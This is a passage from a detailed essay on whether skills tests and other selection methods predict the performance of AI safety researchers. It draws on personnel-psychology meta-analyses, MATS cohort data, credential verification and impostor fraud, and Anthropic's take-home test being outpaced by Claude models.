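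Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results. Existing staff were hired by some other method, perhaps an interview, which narrows the range of their test scores only to the extent that it favours the same people as the test. The highest correlation they could find between two hiring methods was about 0.50. At that level the right correction is under 10%, unless the employer hired fewer than one applicant in ten. They made no correction where they saw no sound basis for one, which is the main reason the estimate for cognitive tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

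Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Sackett and colleagues made assumptions about how much the range of test scores narrows among existing workers when they could have looked it up. Most of the data on cognitive tests come from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which state unemployment offices in the US used for career guidance and to refer people to employers, as Cucina and Hayes explain in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. The test's manual records the spread of scores in each group of workers, which was much narrower than in the working population as a whole. Ones and Viswesvaran add that employers often re-check tests they already use, so existing staff may have been hired using the test being studied. Dismissals, promotions and declined offers narrow the range further. They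 also reject making no correction when in doubt, because a deliberately low estimate is still biased.

The working population is a questionable comparison group, since the people who apply for any one job tend to be more alike than the public. Ones and Viswesvaran cite evidence that this difference is only about 10%. But *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) says that using national norms instead of recent local applicants is a source of inflated figures for cognitive tests.

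Recent studies also give low figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2024) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. This does not settle the matter, because the analysis corrected for range restriction only in the studies of applicants. Ones and Viswesvaran had already criticised an early version for not correcting the studies of existing staff. They also suspected that it included too many studies designed to promote new kinds of test.

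The debate then turned to the ranking itself. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, point out that if reviewers correct one method's figure for range restriction but not another's, the correction may account for the gap between them. They also object to ranking cognitive ability against interviews, because cognitive ability is a quality of the person, while interviews are a way of measuring people and may partly measure cognitive ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, answer both points and reply that most of the criticisms are unrelated to their policy of making no correction when in doubt.

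Employers of graduates have to decide how to use cognitive tests while researchers still disagree about them. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing for Selection*, want employers to give the tests less weight in graduate and professional hiring now and eventually replace them. They think the evidence is weaker than employers have assumed and that early, heavy use of the tests keeps disadvantaged applicants out of the professions. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, argue for keeping them. Their co-authors include Ones and Viswesvaran, so the two sides have not moved much closer to agreement.

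The objection to the ranking matters most for work tests. The 0.42 for structured interviews includes a correction for range restriction in some of the studies, but the 0.33 for work tests includes none, so the real gap may be smaller than the one in the table. Hunter estimated that cognitive test scores varied only 0.67 times as much among existing staff as in the working population. If the same were true of work tests, the standard formula would raise 0.33 to about 0.46, and the gain from taking the top 10% would rise from 0.58 to 0.81 standard deviations. If Sackett and colleagues are right, the figure stays close to 0.33. Both figures are below 0.54, and an assessor who still advertises work tests with that number is relying on evidence that was discredited twenty years ago.

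### Why research performance is hard to measure

A test's measured validity also depends on how well the measure of job performance captures the job, and performance is easier to measure in some jobs than in others. Sackett and colleagues cite a study that counted how many items supermarket cashiers processed per minute in four separate weeks. One week's figures correlated 0.80 with another's, and the four weeks together had a reliability of 0.95. A week's output is probably a less reliable measure of a researcher, who may spend that week on an experiment that fails and need another month to find out whether the failure was informative.

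Employers can use supervisors' ratings instead, but supervisors agree with each other less about performance in complex jobs (average reliability of about 0.48) than in simple ones (about 0.60).

Employers could judge a safety researcher's work better if they waited longer, but few can wait long enough. The value of a safety paper depends partly on whether others manage to build on it and whether its method still works on later models. Neither is clear after six months. A supervisor rating a researcher at that point will probably look at speed, the number of papers and how easy the person is to work with. A test could predict that rating very well and still predict poorly whose research will matter.

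A researcher's record also depends on the supervisor and the project. One fellow may join a mentor who has a well-chosen question and working code, while an equally able fellow gets a question that turns out to have no answer. No test taken beforehand could predict that difference. A company with hundreds of people in the same job can expect such luck to even out, but a programme whose mentors take one or two fellows each cannot.

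Output is also unequal. Schmidt and Hunter's 48% means that a professional at the 84th percentile produces about 48% more than an average one, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. In research, a handful of people may produce most of the important results. The correlation between test scores and performance among the people hired can then change a lot depending on whether the sample includes one of those few.

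An AI safety employer that checks its own test against its hires' performance could wrongly conclude that a useful test is worthless. Suppose the test's true validity is 0.33, the employer hires the top 10% on the test alone, and one supervisor rates each hire with the reliability typical of complex jobs. Range restriction cuts the correlation among the hires to about 0.14, and the unreliable ratings cut it further to about 0.10. The employer would need nearly 800 hires to have a good chance of distinguishing that from zero. The same problem could arise when a fellowship such as MATS compares its selection scores with its mentors' later ratings.

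There is little evidence from jobs close to research or engineering. Roth and colleagues sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, with receptionists near the bottom, computer troubleshooters in the fourth level and scientists at the top. They found no clear trend across these levels in how well work tests predicted performance. This is mildly encouraging because it gives no sign that the tests stop working as jobs get harder.

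Schmidt and Hunter reported that the validity of cognitive tests rose with job complexity, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.56 in complex technical jobs and 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Ones and Viswesvaran still recommend using separate figures for each level of complexity. If they are right, a reasoning test might predict research engineers' performance well. But the high figures include the disputed range-restriction correction.

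None of these averages is specific to AI research. The studies behind the 0.33 average for work tests date from 2005 or earlier, before candidates or employees could use AI models to write code.

### What a four-hour task can show

A timed work test measures maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest for a short time. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this from typical performance over a long period. In the 1980s, the US Army had soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers presumably did their best because they were being watched, so the exercise also measured maximum performance.

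A four-hour work test can show a good deal about how well a candidate carries out technical work. In that time, a candidate can get unfamiliar code running, find a bug, run a small experiment, notice that a result looks too good and explain what it means. An outside assessor could score most of this against a checklist, because whoever wrote the task knows where the bug is.

Research taste is harder to score because nobody knows the right answers. An assessor could show candidates five project proposals and ask which they would pursue and why, but would have to mark the replies against the opinions of senior researchers. If researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind prefer different proposals, a high score only shows that the candidate agrees with whoever wrote the marking scheme. Markers might agree more easily on which reasons are bad than on which proposal is best, so this task could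 rule out some candidates without identifying the most promising ones.

A short test reveals even less about independence, because it supplies the question, deadline and definition of success that an independent researcher has to come up with. The 12-hour research task that Neel Nanda sets is a better test of independence, since the candidate has time to pursue a wrong approach and decide whether to abandon it. But 12 hours is far less than the three months that some employers told MATS was too short.

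However, observing candidates for longer does not necessarily predict their performance more accurately. In Schmidt and Hunter's table, job tryouts, in which the employer judges people by how they do the job itself, have a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.54 for work tests. Both figures come from the 1984 review, so the comparison is shaky. The same table gives 0.49 for ratings by colleagues and 0.26 for reference checks. That pattern fits AI safety employers' preference for people a trusted colleague has worked with, and their low opinion of ordinary academic references.

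A test of execution is also more useful to some employers than to others. Sackett and colleagues suggest that an organisation can reasonably select for maximum performance if its training, leadership and culture are strong enough to keep people working near their best. A lab with experienced research managers may be able to give a fast, accurate newcomer a good question and regular correction. A small safety organisation with one overworked senior researcher can't do this, so a high score for execution is less useful to it.

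## Checks of selection scores inside AI safety programmes

The published averages for work tests come from other kinds of job, so an assessor would learn something new from even a small check on AI safety researchers. MATS has the best data for such a check, because it scores its applicants and its mentors later rate the people it admits. In an analysis from MATS (2026), dated 10 May, applicants with high coding scores were more likely to get a place, but their mentors did not later rate them any higher.

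The analysis consists of 31 short reports on cohorts 6 to 10. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the tenth cohort. That cohort's mentors had not rated anyone by May, so every comparison with performance uses earlier cohorts. Most of these comparisons involve fewer than 100 fellows.

The analysis has no named author and reads like a working document. It lists software bugs, and a note that something was "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did part of the work. Some of its conclusions contradict its own figures, so the tables are more reliable than the text around them. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, for example, describes scores on a policy writing test as "visibly higher" for the applicants mentors wanted, although both groups averaged 3.2.

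### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* uses a statistic called AUC to measure how well coding scores predicted admission. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. All three cohorts in the table took the same CodeSignal test.

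| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Accepted | AUC for acceptance | Fellows with score and rating | Correlation of score with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The AUC figures are less impressive than they look. Reviewers probably saw the scores, so the figures partly show that reviewers used the test. The analysis also gives anyone caught cheating a score of zero, which probably raises the AUC a little.

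The correlations with mentors' ratings are harder to dismiss. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. The minus sign could be due to chance, but a strong positive relation among the fellows is very unlikely. If mentors remembered the coding scores when they rated people, that would have raised the correlation, yet it is still close to zero.

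The analysis recommends that MATS drop CodeSignal or give it less weight. For the application round that closed on 6 September 2026, MATS still told applicants to its empirical track to expect one or two standardised tests, covering research taste and technical implementation.

### How selection can hide a useful test

Mentors rated only the people who got in, so the lack of correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings doesn't show that the scores are uninformative about applicants. If they were, dropping the test would clearly be right. Ordinary range restriction can't fully explain the result, because the standard correction leaves a correlation of zero at zero. But admitting people on the sum of their strengths can explain it, since weak coders then get in only if they are strong in some other way.

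Nine applicants to a hypothetical programme are each scored 1, 2 or 3 for coding and for research judgement, with one applicant for each combination of scores. Their later performance equals their coding score plus twice their judgement score. Among all nine, coding scores correlate with performance at 0.45, which is higher than the correlation for the average work test. The programme adds the two scores and admits the top three applicants.

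| Fellow | Coding | Judgement | Total used for admission | Later performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The two best coders average 8 for performance, and Fellow B, the weaker coder, also scores 8, so the correlation between coding and performance among the fellows is exactly zero. This is an example of collider bias, which arises here because Fellow B was admitted for excellent judgement, and that judgement then made up for the weaker coding during the programme.

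The programme in this example gives coding too much weight. Choosing on judgement alone would produce three fellows with the same average performance. But if the programme had only one place, judgement alone couldn't separate three applicants who average 8, while the coding score would identify the one who will reach 9. A zero correlation among fellows is a reason to reconsider how much the test counts, but it doesn't show that the test is worthless.

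The effect is also large under more realistic assumptions. Suppose a coding test's correlation with performance among all applicants is 0.33, the average for work tests. Coding and one unrelated quality count equally towards both admission and performance, and the programme takes the top 10% on the total. The correlation among fellows is then about 0.08, or about 0.06 if mentors' ratings are as unreliable as supervisors' ratings in other complex jobs. The 10% admission rate is close to MATS's, which was between 8% and 13% for applicants with coding scores. A correlation of 0.06 is around the highest that is consistent with the results from the three cohorts, so the test's correlation among all applicants could be 0.33, but MATS's results don't favour this.

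There is some evidence that MATS admits people on their combined strengths. In the tenth cohort it did so openly, using a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. The mentors in each stream then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures, including the composite and the coding test, each applicant scored above the median on. Mentors ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none of the measures and 67% of those who were above it on all five.

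The correlations come from the earlier cohorts, in which the streams chose their own fellows without a shared formula. The mentors' separate marks still contain a hint of the same trade-off. Coding scores had almost no relation to marks for domain skill, but their correlations with marks for commitment to the mission were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This could be because reviewers accepted weaker coders who cared a great deal about AI safety and strong coders who cared less, or because strong coders in the whole applicant pool tended to care less. The data can't separate the two explanations.

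MATS could find out by admitting a few borderline applicants without looking at their coding scores. Until it does, an employer could reasonably ignore small differences in CodeSignal scores between strong candidates. The results are much weaker grounds for hiring someone who can barely code.

### What the mentors' ratings measure

The mentors' ratings may also be a poor way to check the CodeSignal test. MATS found that each mentor's four ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, so the rating for domain skill partly reflects commitment and knowledge of AI safety. The analysis has no separate measure of how well fellows coded, so the test could have predicted their coding well and still been unrelated to their mentors' ratings.

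Other measures of performance also agree poorly with the ratings. During the programme, fellows write a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. The grades also had almost no relation to whether the fellow later published. An assessor would therefore have to tell employers which measure its test predicted.

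Ratings are also a doubtful way to track quality over time. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, written from MATS's side, reported that mentors' ratings, placements and CodeSignal scores had "consistently increased". The acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. But the mean ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* were 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for cohorts 6 to 9, at most a small and unsteady rise. The earlier statement may rest on older cohorts or other data. Fellows may also have improved without any change in the ratings, if mentors compare them with other recent fellows rather than a fixed standard.

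### What the rest of the application predicts

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates how much of the variation in ratings the whole application, not just the coding test, could explain. The features were the coding score, education, counts of background skills and, from cohort 8 onwards, scores from a central review. Together they explained 8% of the variation among 57 fellows in cohort 7, 34% among 67 in cohort 8 and 26% among 55 in cohort 9. The paper's summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is wrong for cohorts 8 and 9.

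These percentages are too high, because a regression on so few people partly fits noise. Cohorts 8 and 9 seem to have had nine features each. Nine columns of random numbers would explain, on average, about 14% of the variation among 67 people and about 17% among 55. The usual adjustment for this reduces the three results to roughly zero, 23% and 12%.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that MATS's applications predict ratings about as well as good hiring methods predict performance elsewhere. The adjusted figures for cohorts 8 and 9 correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34 among people MATS had already selected. Structured interviews, the best method in the revised estimates from personnel psychology, average 0.42. MATS therefore seems too pessimistic when it concludes that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and that the most it can hope for is to spot people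 who are unlikely to succeed.

Much of the predictive power in the later cohorts probably came from the central review, which scored applicants on research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. In cohort 9, those review scores explained 18% of the variation on their own, before any adjustment. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also describes an attempt to sort earlier applicants' résumés into tiers with a language model. These tiers explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 17% for the central review. The attempt used a simplified version of the system that MATS built for the tenth cohort, so it was not a fair test of what a language model can do. Still, an outside assessor might offer employers more by having experienced people read a candidate's past research than by selling another coding score.

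An applicant's publication record was the most useful feature for predicting who would publish after the programme. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for all the application features together. However, these come from the same fellows used to fit the model, only 21 of them in one cohort, so the real figures are probably lower. Employers can also look up publications themselves.

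References from inside the field helped applicants get in. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that, among applicants to the tenth cohort, mentors ranked 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. Part of that gap must come from other differences between the groups, since applicants with such a referee have usually worked in the field already.

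The link with later performance is much weaker. Among 86 fellows in cohort 9, those with a referee at a safety organisation got an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Once MATS accounted for the central review scores, having such a referee added no predictive power. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning did slightly worse than the rest (7.18 against 7.67), although in the following cohort, applicants with one were more likely than average to be ranked.

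These comparisons cover only where the referee worked, so they can't show how accurate a trusted colleague's detailed opinion of someone's work is, which is what employers told MATS they valued. Collider bias may also affect the comparisons, since applicants without a well-placed referee presumably needed other strengths to get in.

### Tests of research taste and research engineering

For its tenth cohort, MATS also tried a test of research taste, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. Nearly 400 people took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their results with the mentors' choices.

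| Result on the research-taste test | Applicants | Share whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

The remaining 24 were applicants flagged for misusing AI tools. The test's AUC for predicting who would be ranked was 0.63, about the same as the composite score's among the same people. Its correlation with the composite was only 0.03, so it measured something that the rest of the application did not.

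It is too early to conclude that the test measures research taste. The streams had opted in to the test, so the mentors choosing candidates may well have seen the results and acted on them, which would produce the same pattern even if the test predicted nothing about research. Ratings of the tenth cohort will provide a better check, but only for the people who got in.

A second test is closer to the idea of a shared assessment. Applicants to Megastream, the large stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI mentors, complete a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes the test's design to Anthropic. So researchers at two competing labs have been willing to use one test to help choose people, at least for temporary places in an outside programme.

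MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the take-home results of 87 applicants with their other scores. The take-home results had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26) and 0.15 with CodeSignal (−0.08 to 0.36). A moderate relation remains possible, given these intervals and the fact that all 87 applicants had already passed several stages. Nobody has yet compared the take-home scores with how well fellows do, so a weak correlation between two tests can't show which one is better.

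The take-home exercise seems to have mattered a good deal to the mentors who set it. The six people who got an offer from Megastream averaged 32 on it, while the 80 rejected after it averaged 22. Yet about 29% of those 80 were on at least one stream's list, presumably a different stream's. Many people Anthropic and OpenAI researchers turned down were therefore good enough for other mentors at the same programme.

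Mentors in different research areas also look for different skills. According to MATS, interpretability streams favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. A shared assessment would be more useful if it reported separate scores, because a single total would hide the differences that matter to each employer.

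MATS found a similar conflict between its composite score and the judgement of a single experienced mentor. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at 23 applicants who had trained with Neel Nanda. Fourteen fell short of the composite cut-off, but mentors still ranked eight of them (57%), almost the same share as the five of nine (56%) among trainees who had passed. This suggests that a mentor who knows someone's work will not defer to a central score. It doesn't prove that the composite was wrong, because Nanda runs his own selection process and may have done much of the ranking himself.

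### Checks by other organisations

Outside MATS, the evidence is mostly impressions. Arcadia Impact, an organisation in London, set up a team of eight to work with the UK AI Security Institute on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours on a research proposal, then graded the proposals without knowing who had written them. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (draganover and Robertson, 2026) reports that Andrew Draganov, who leads the team's research, found the proposals and references the most informative parts of the process. He thought those two alone would have measured research ability about as well as the full process, and that interviews were useful mainly for judging whether someone would fit in.

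The test cost about $10,000 and took 200 hours of applicants' time, so there would be an obvious case for sharing it if it worked. But Draganov was writing only four months into building the team, too early to know how well the hires would do. His confidence in the test as a hiring manager helps predict what employers will accept, but it is little evidence that the test predicts job performance.

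A student group at Yale compared its selection scores with how involved the people it admitted later became. The group is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its fellowship was an introductory discussion programme, much lighter than a research fellowship. Interviewers scored applicants on six qualities, and McCurdy and Woodside later ranked those admitted on a scale from dropping out to becoming the group's president. The correlations between scores and involvement for four cohorts in 2019 and 2020 were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

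They had started looking into this because several people who barely got in had become some of the most active members. However, their figures can't rule out that the interview was useful, because they ranked at most 17 people at a time. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance.

One reader also objected that selection could have hidden a real relation. The reader pointed out that height has little to do with pay among professional basketball players, but teams aren't wrong to pick tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some rounds they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so their selection had removed few low scorers. They couldn't use the rejected applicants for comparison, because almost none of them had later taken part in the group. They responded by switching to admitting everyone who met a basic standard.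 This also tests the interview much better, because people with low scores stay in the data.

Organisations that analyse their hiring may still check the wrong outcome. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports groups like Yale's, examined 85 applications for an engineering job. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full stack engineer* compares details of the applicants' CVs with whether they passed the hiring round. This comparison can help an employer predict its own decisions, but it can't show whether those decisions were good.

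Abraham Rowe has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 charities and similar organisations. He writes in Good Structures' *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* (2025) that he has rarely seen an organisation check whether its hiring scores predicted later performance, or find out how rejected candidates fared. He thinks most of these organisations hire sensibly by nonprofit standards.

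A reader who works in animal welfare replied that a small charity can't afford such checks and hires too few people to learn much from them, and suggested that a central body could do them for many organisations. An outside assessor could have this advantage over any single employer. If several employers used its test but made their own decisions, some people with low scores would still get jobs, and the assessor could find out how they did. But the employers would need to share performance ratings, and none of them has an obvious reason to do so until the test has been shown to work.

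## Verifying results and resisting cheating

An outside score can mislead an employer in two ways. Someone other than the candidate may have earned it, or leaks, coaching or AI may have made the test so easy to pass that it no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. Identity documents and digital signatures help against impostors and forgers, but they can't fix a test that has become too easy. Both problems get worse when employers share results, because one false result can help a candidate at several employers, and many more people have a reason to learn the questions in advance.

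### Proving that a result belongs to the candidate

An assessor has to establish who sat the test, make sure that person did the work, and send employers a record the candidate can't alter, which takes more than one check.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document compared with a face | The person who starts the test matches the document | Whether the document is genuine, and who does the work afterwards |
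| Supervised testing | The same person worked throughout, without visible help | Hidden help, especially if the supervisor watches through a webcam |
| Signed digital credential | A particular assessor issued this record and nobody has changed it | Whether the test was sound, and whether the person presenting the record took it |
| Lookup at the assessor | The assessor still stands behind the record today | The same gaps as for a signed credential |

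The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a standard for signed credentials called the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model*. An assessor writes a record containing details such as a name, a score and a date, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from it. The candidate keeps both and sends them to a lab, which checks them with the matching public key. If the candidate has changed a single digit of the score, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can make a new signature that passes.

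The W3C standard states that a successful check does not make the claims in a record true. An assessor that let everyone cheat could sign its results as securely as a careful one. The signature also doesn't show that the person presenting the record took the test. The record can name a second key that belongs to the candidate, and the lab can ask the candidate to prove control of it, but people can lend a key as easily as a password. Impersonation is harder if the assessor photographs whoever takes the test and the lab compares the photograph with the person it interviews.

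The older and simpler method is for the lab to enter a reference number on the assessor's website and see the current record, including any correction or withdrawal. But this tells the assessor where each candidate is applying, which is sensitive for someone who works at a rival lab. The lookup also stops working if the assessor closes. Still, the field has few enough employers that a lookup page would probably be adequate against forged certificates, which are the easiest part of the problem to solve.

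### Impostor applicants

Recent fraud in remote hiring has relied more on impersonation than on forged results. The clearest evidence concerns North Korea, whose government places thousands of workers in remote computing jobs at western companies and takes most of their pay. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes how these workers now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, vouch for false identities and even submit fingerprints. They also rent social media accounts with years of real activity, and hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to do interviews for them.

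On the day of that warning, 13 October 2026, the US government announced charges against 14 people and the seizure of about 187 devices. The schemes affected more than 70 US companies, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026). Agents had searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas. These are homes where an accomplice keeps an employer's laptop online so that the worker seems to be in the United States. Prosecutors accuse two Americans of helping a group of North Koreans earn over $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, Greig reported in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

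Greig's list of industries includes healthcare, cybersecurity, retail and manufacturing, but not AI development. A lab would have more to lose than most of these companies, since the FBI found that the workers almost always copy data from their employers' systems. The danger is greatest in fully remote jobs. A stranger would struggle to replace someone who had already spent two days in METR's office on a work trial.

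Stand-ins are a serious problem for an outside assessor because a stand-in can be a real person with real documents. They could pass an identity check, take a supervised test honestly and receive a valid signed credential. The fraud happens later, when someone else does the job. The FBI concludes that no single indicator is reliable and recommends "identity in depth", meaning repeated checks throughout hiring and employment. An assessor can supply one of those checks, but the employer has to make the rest.

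The FBI also warns that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of flagging honest applicants. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 test-takers are impostors, and a screening tool catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag four or five impostors and about 20 honest people. An applicant whom a shared assessor wrongly rejects might lose access to every employer that relies on it, rather than just one, so the assessor would need human review and a way to appeal.

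### How a genuine score loses its meaning

Candidates can also raise their scores without an impersonator, and the oldest way is to learn the questions in advance. Anyone who has taken a test can describe it to friends or online, and preparation companies collect these descriptions.

Coaching for Anthropic's coding screen is already a business. In *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026*, Teki (2026), a paid coach, reports that three clients in a single month faced six stages of problems, where earlier candidates had faced four. One of them had practised a well-known problem from the older version until she knew it thoroughly. Teki also says that Anthropic has rotated its problems and that reviewers now watch for memorised answers. Three clients are a small sample, and a coach who sells a guide benefits from news that the test has changed. But if the account is right, coaches were describing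 the new version within weeks.

Some coaching does make people better. A candidate who spends a month building small programs may become a better engineer, but memorising a solution teaches very little. An employer can't tell from the score how a candidate prepared.

Candidates who retake a test and show only their best result can inflate their scores without learning anything. If luck on the day accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, someone who does this with three attempts gains about 0.38 standard deviations on average, which would move them from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. An assessor that checks identities can count attempts and report them all. It could also require a twelve-month wait between attempts, as Anthropic does between applications, but a candidate who had a bad day would then have to wait a year to retake the test for every employer that used it.

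### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explain how a score can become less informative as more depends on it. Each person in their model has a natural score, the one they would get if nobody were watching, which here stands for ability. People also differ in their skill at gaming, meaning how easily they can push their score above that level. A candidate with free evenings, money for a coach and friends who have taken the test can do so more easily than one who works full time and knows nobody who has taken it. Employers see only the final score.

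Gaming an assessment does harm mainly when candidates differ in how good they are at it, because employers then can't tell whether a high score comes from ability or gaming. If everyone were equally good at it, all scores would rise by the same amount, employers would allow for it, and the ranking would stay the same.

A simple version of the model shows why the stakes matter. A candidate with natural score η and gaming skill γ chooses a final score *a* that makes this as large as possible:

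*sβa* − (*a* − η)² / 2γ

Here *s* is the stakes, and β is how far employers raise their estimate of someone's ability for each extra point on the test. The second term is the cost of pushing the score above its natural level. The best choice for the candidate is:

*a* = η + γ*sβ*

The inflation, γ*sβ*, is larger for people who are good at gaming, and higher stakes widen the gap between them and everyone else. Employers respond by trusting the score less, which lowers β and discourages only some of the gaming. If ability and gaming skill are unrelated and have the same spread, β settles where β = 1/(1 + *s*²β²), and the correlation between score and ability is the square root of β. The correlation is 1 with nothing at stake, and falls to 0.83 when *s* is 1, 0.71 when *s* is 2, and 0.45 when *s* is 10.

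Frankel and Kartik point out that showing results to additional observers can make them less informative for the observers who already had them. This is a direct objection to a shared assessment. A test that works well for one safety organisation may work less well for all its users, including that organisation, once ten employers accept it. The stakes for candidates would rise, though not tenfold, because a candidate can take only one job.

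Gaming does less harm if the skill it takes is also useful at work. For example, someone who prepares thoroughly for a test may also prepare thoroughly for an experiment. An assessor can also make gaming harder by supervising the test and using new questions, which has the same effect in the model as lowering the stakes.

The model fits AI help less well because it assumes that a person's natural score is always part of their final score. If an AI system does the whole task, the final score doesn't reflect the candidate's ability at all. Otherwise, a cheap tool that everyone can use should make scores more informative, because it narrows the differences in gaming skill.

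### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic has already lost two versions of a successful hiring test in this way. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes what happened, from the perspective of the engineer who designed the test. In late 2023 the company lacked performance engineers, who make AI models run fast on specialised chips. A post on Twitter attracted more promising candidates than its interviewers could handle, so Hume spent two weeks building a take-home test.

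Candidates received a simulated chip and a slow program, and had four hours to make the program finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible. Hume wanted a task that resembled the job, needed no narrow expertise, and was deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish. He also wanted it to offer many separate improvements, so that the score did not depend on a single insight. Candidates could use AI, but Hume expected them to still need their own skills because AI systems had more trouble completely solving long problems.

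About 1,000 people completed the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineering team. The top scorer in the first batch soon found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, and Anthropic might have passed them over based on their CVs. Hume cites such cases as evidence that the test is predictive, but gives no correlation between scores and later performance.

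By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. The new version also cut the limit to two hours, because four-hour sessions were hard to schedule and had been delaying hiring by weeks.

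That version worked for several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. By the end of the second hour, it had matched the best human result, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. People could still outscore Opus 4.5 if they had unlimited time, but candidates had a time limit.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume doubted that Anthropic could enforce a ban, and he wanted candidates to show what they could add while using the tools they would have on the job. Others proposed requiring candidates to beat Claude's score by a wide margin. But candidates spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, so Hume feared that the best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

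Hume first tried another realistic problem, taken from a difficult piece of work at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 solved that as well when it had longer to think, probably because engineers have written so much about similar problems. By January 2026, Anthropic had adopted a deliberately unusual replacement, in which candidates write programs using a tiny set of permitted instructions, as in certain puzzle games, and get no debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume gave it.

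The odd puzzles are less like the job, and Hume admits that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". A work test that no longer resembles the job needs new evidence that it predicts performance. Hume reports that scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, without giving a figure, and that one of the team's most capable engineers outscored every candidate.

Anthropic then published the original test as an open challenge. It now has a public leaderboard, which Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes as a community project with no link to Anthropic. Publishing it was a sensible way to retire the test, since neither Anthropic nor anyone else could safely use it for hiring again.

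Anthropic has released several stronger models since January and has not published a follow-up about the puzzles. Its managers appear to have reached different conclusions about what to do next. IT之家's Chinese report *编程面试已死* ("The coding interview is dead", 2026) says that Felix Rieseberg, the engineering manager who gave up coding interviews in October, thought the interviews had come to measure Claude's ability more than the judgement, product taste and teamwork a candidate would bring to the job. Rieseberg's team therefore has no coding interview for a shared coding score to replace.

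Other interviews at Anthropic still exclude AI. In June 2026, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) reported that Anthropic bans AI in all five rounds, and that Google has begun letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews to see how well they work with it. The report is second-hand, but if it is accurate, one shared coding test could not suit both companies, because Google wants to assess how candidates use AI, which Anthropic forbids.

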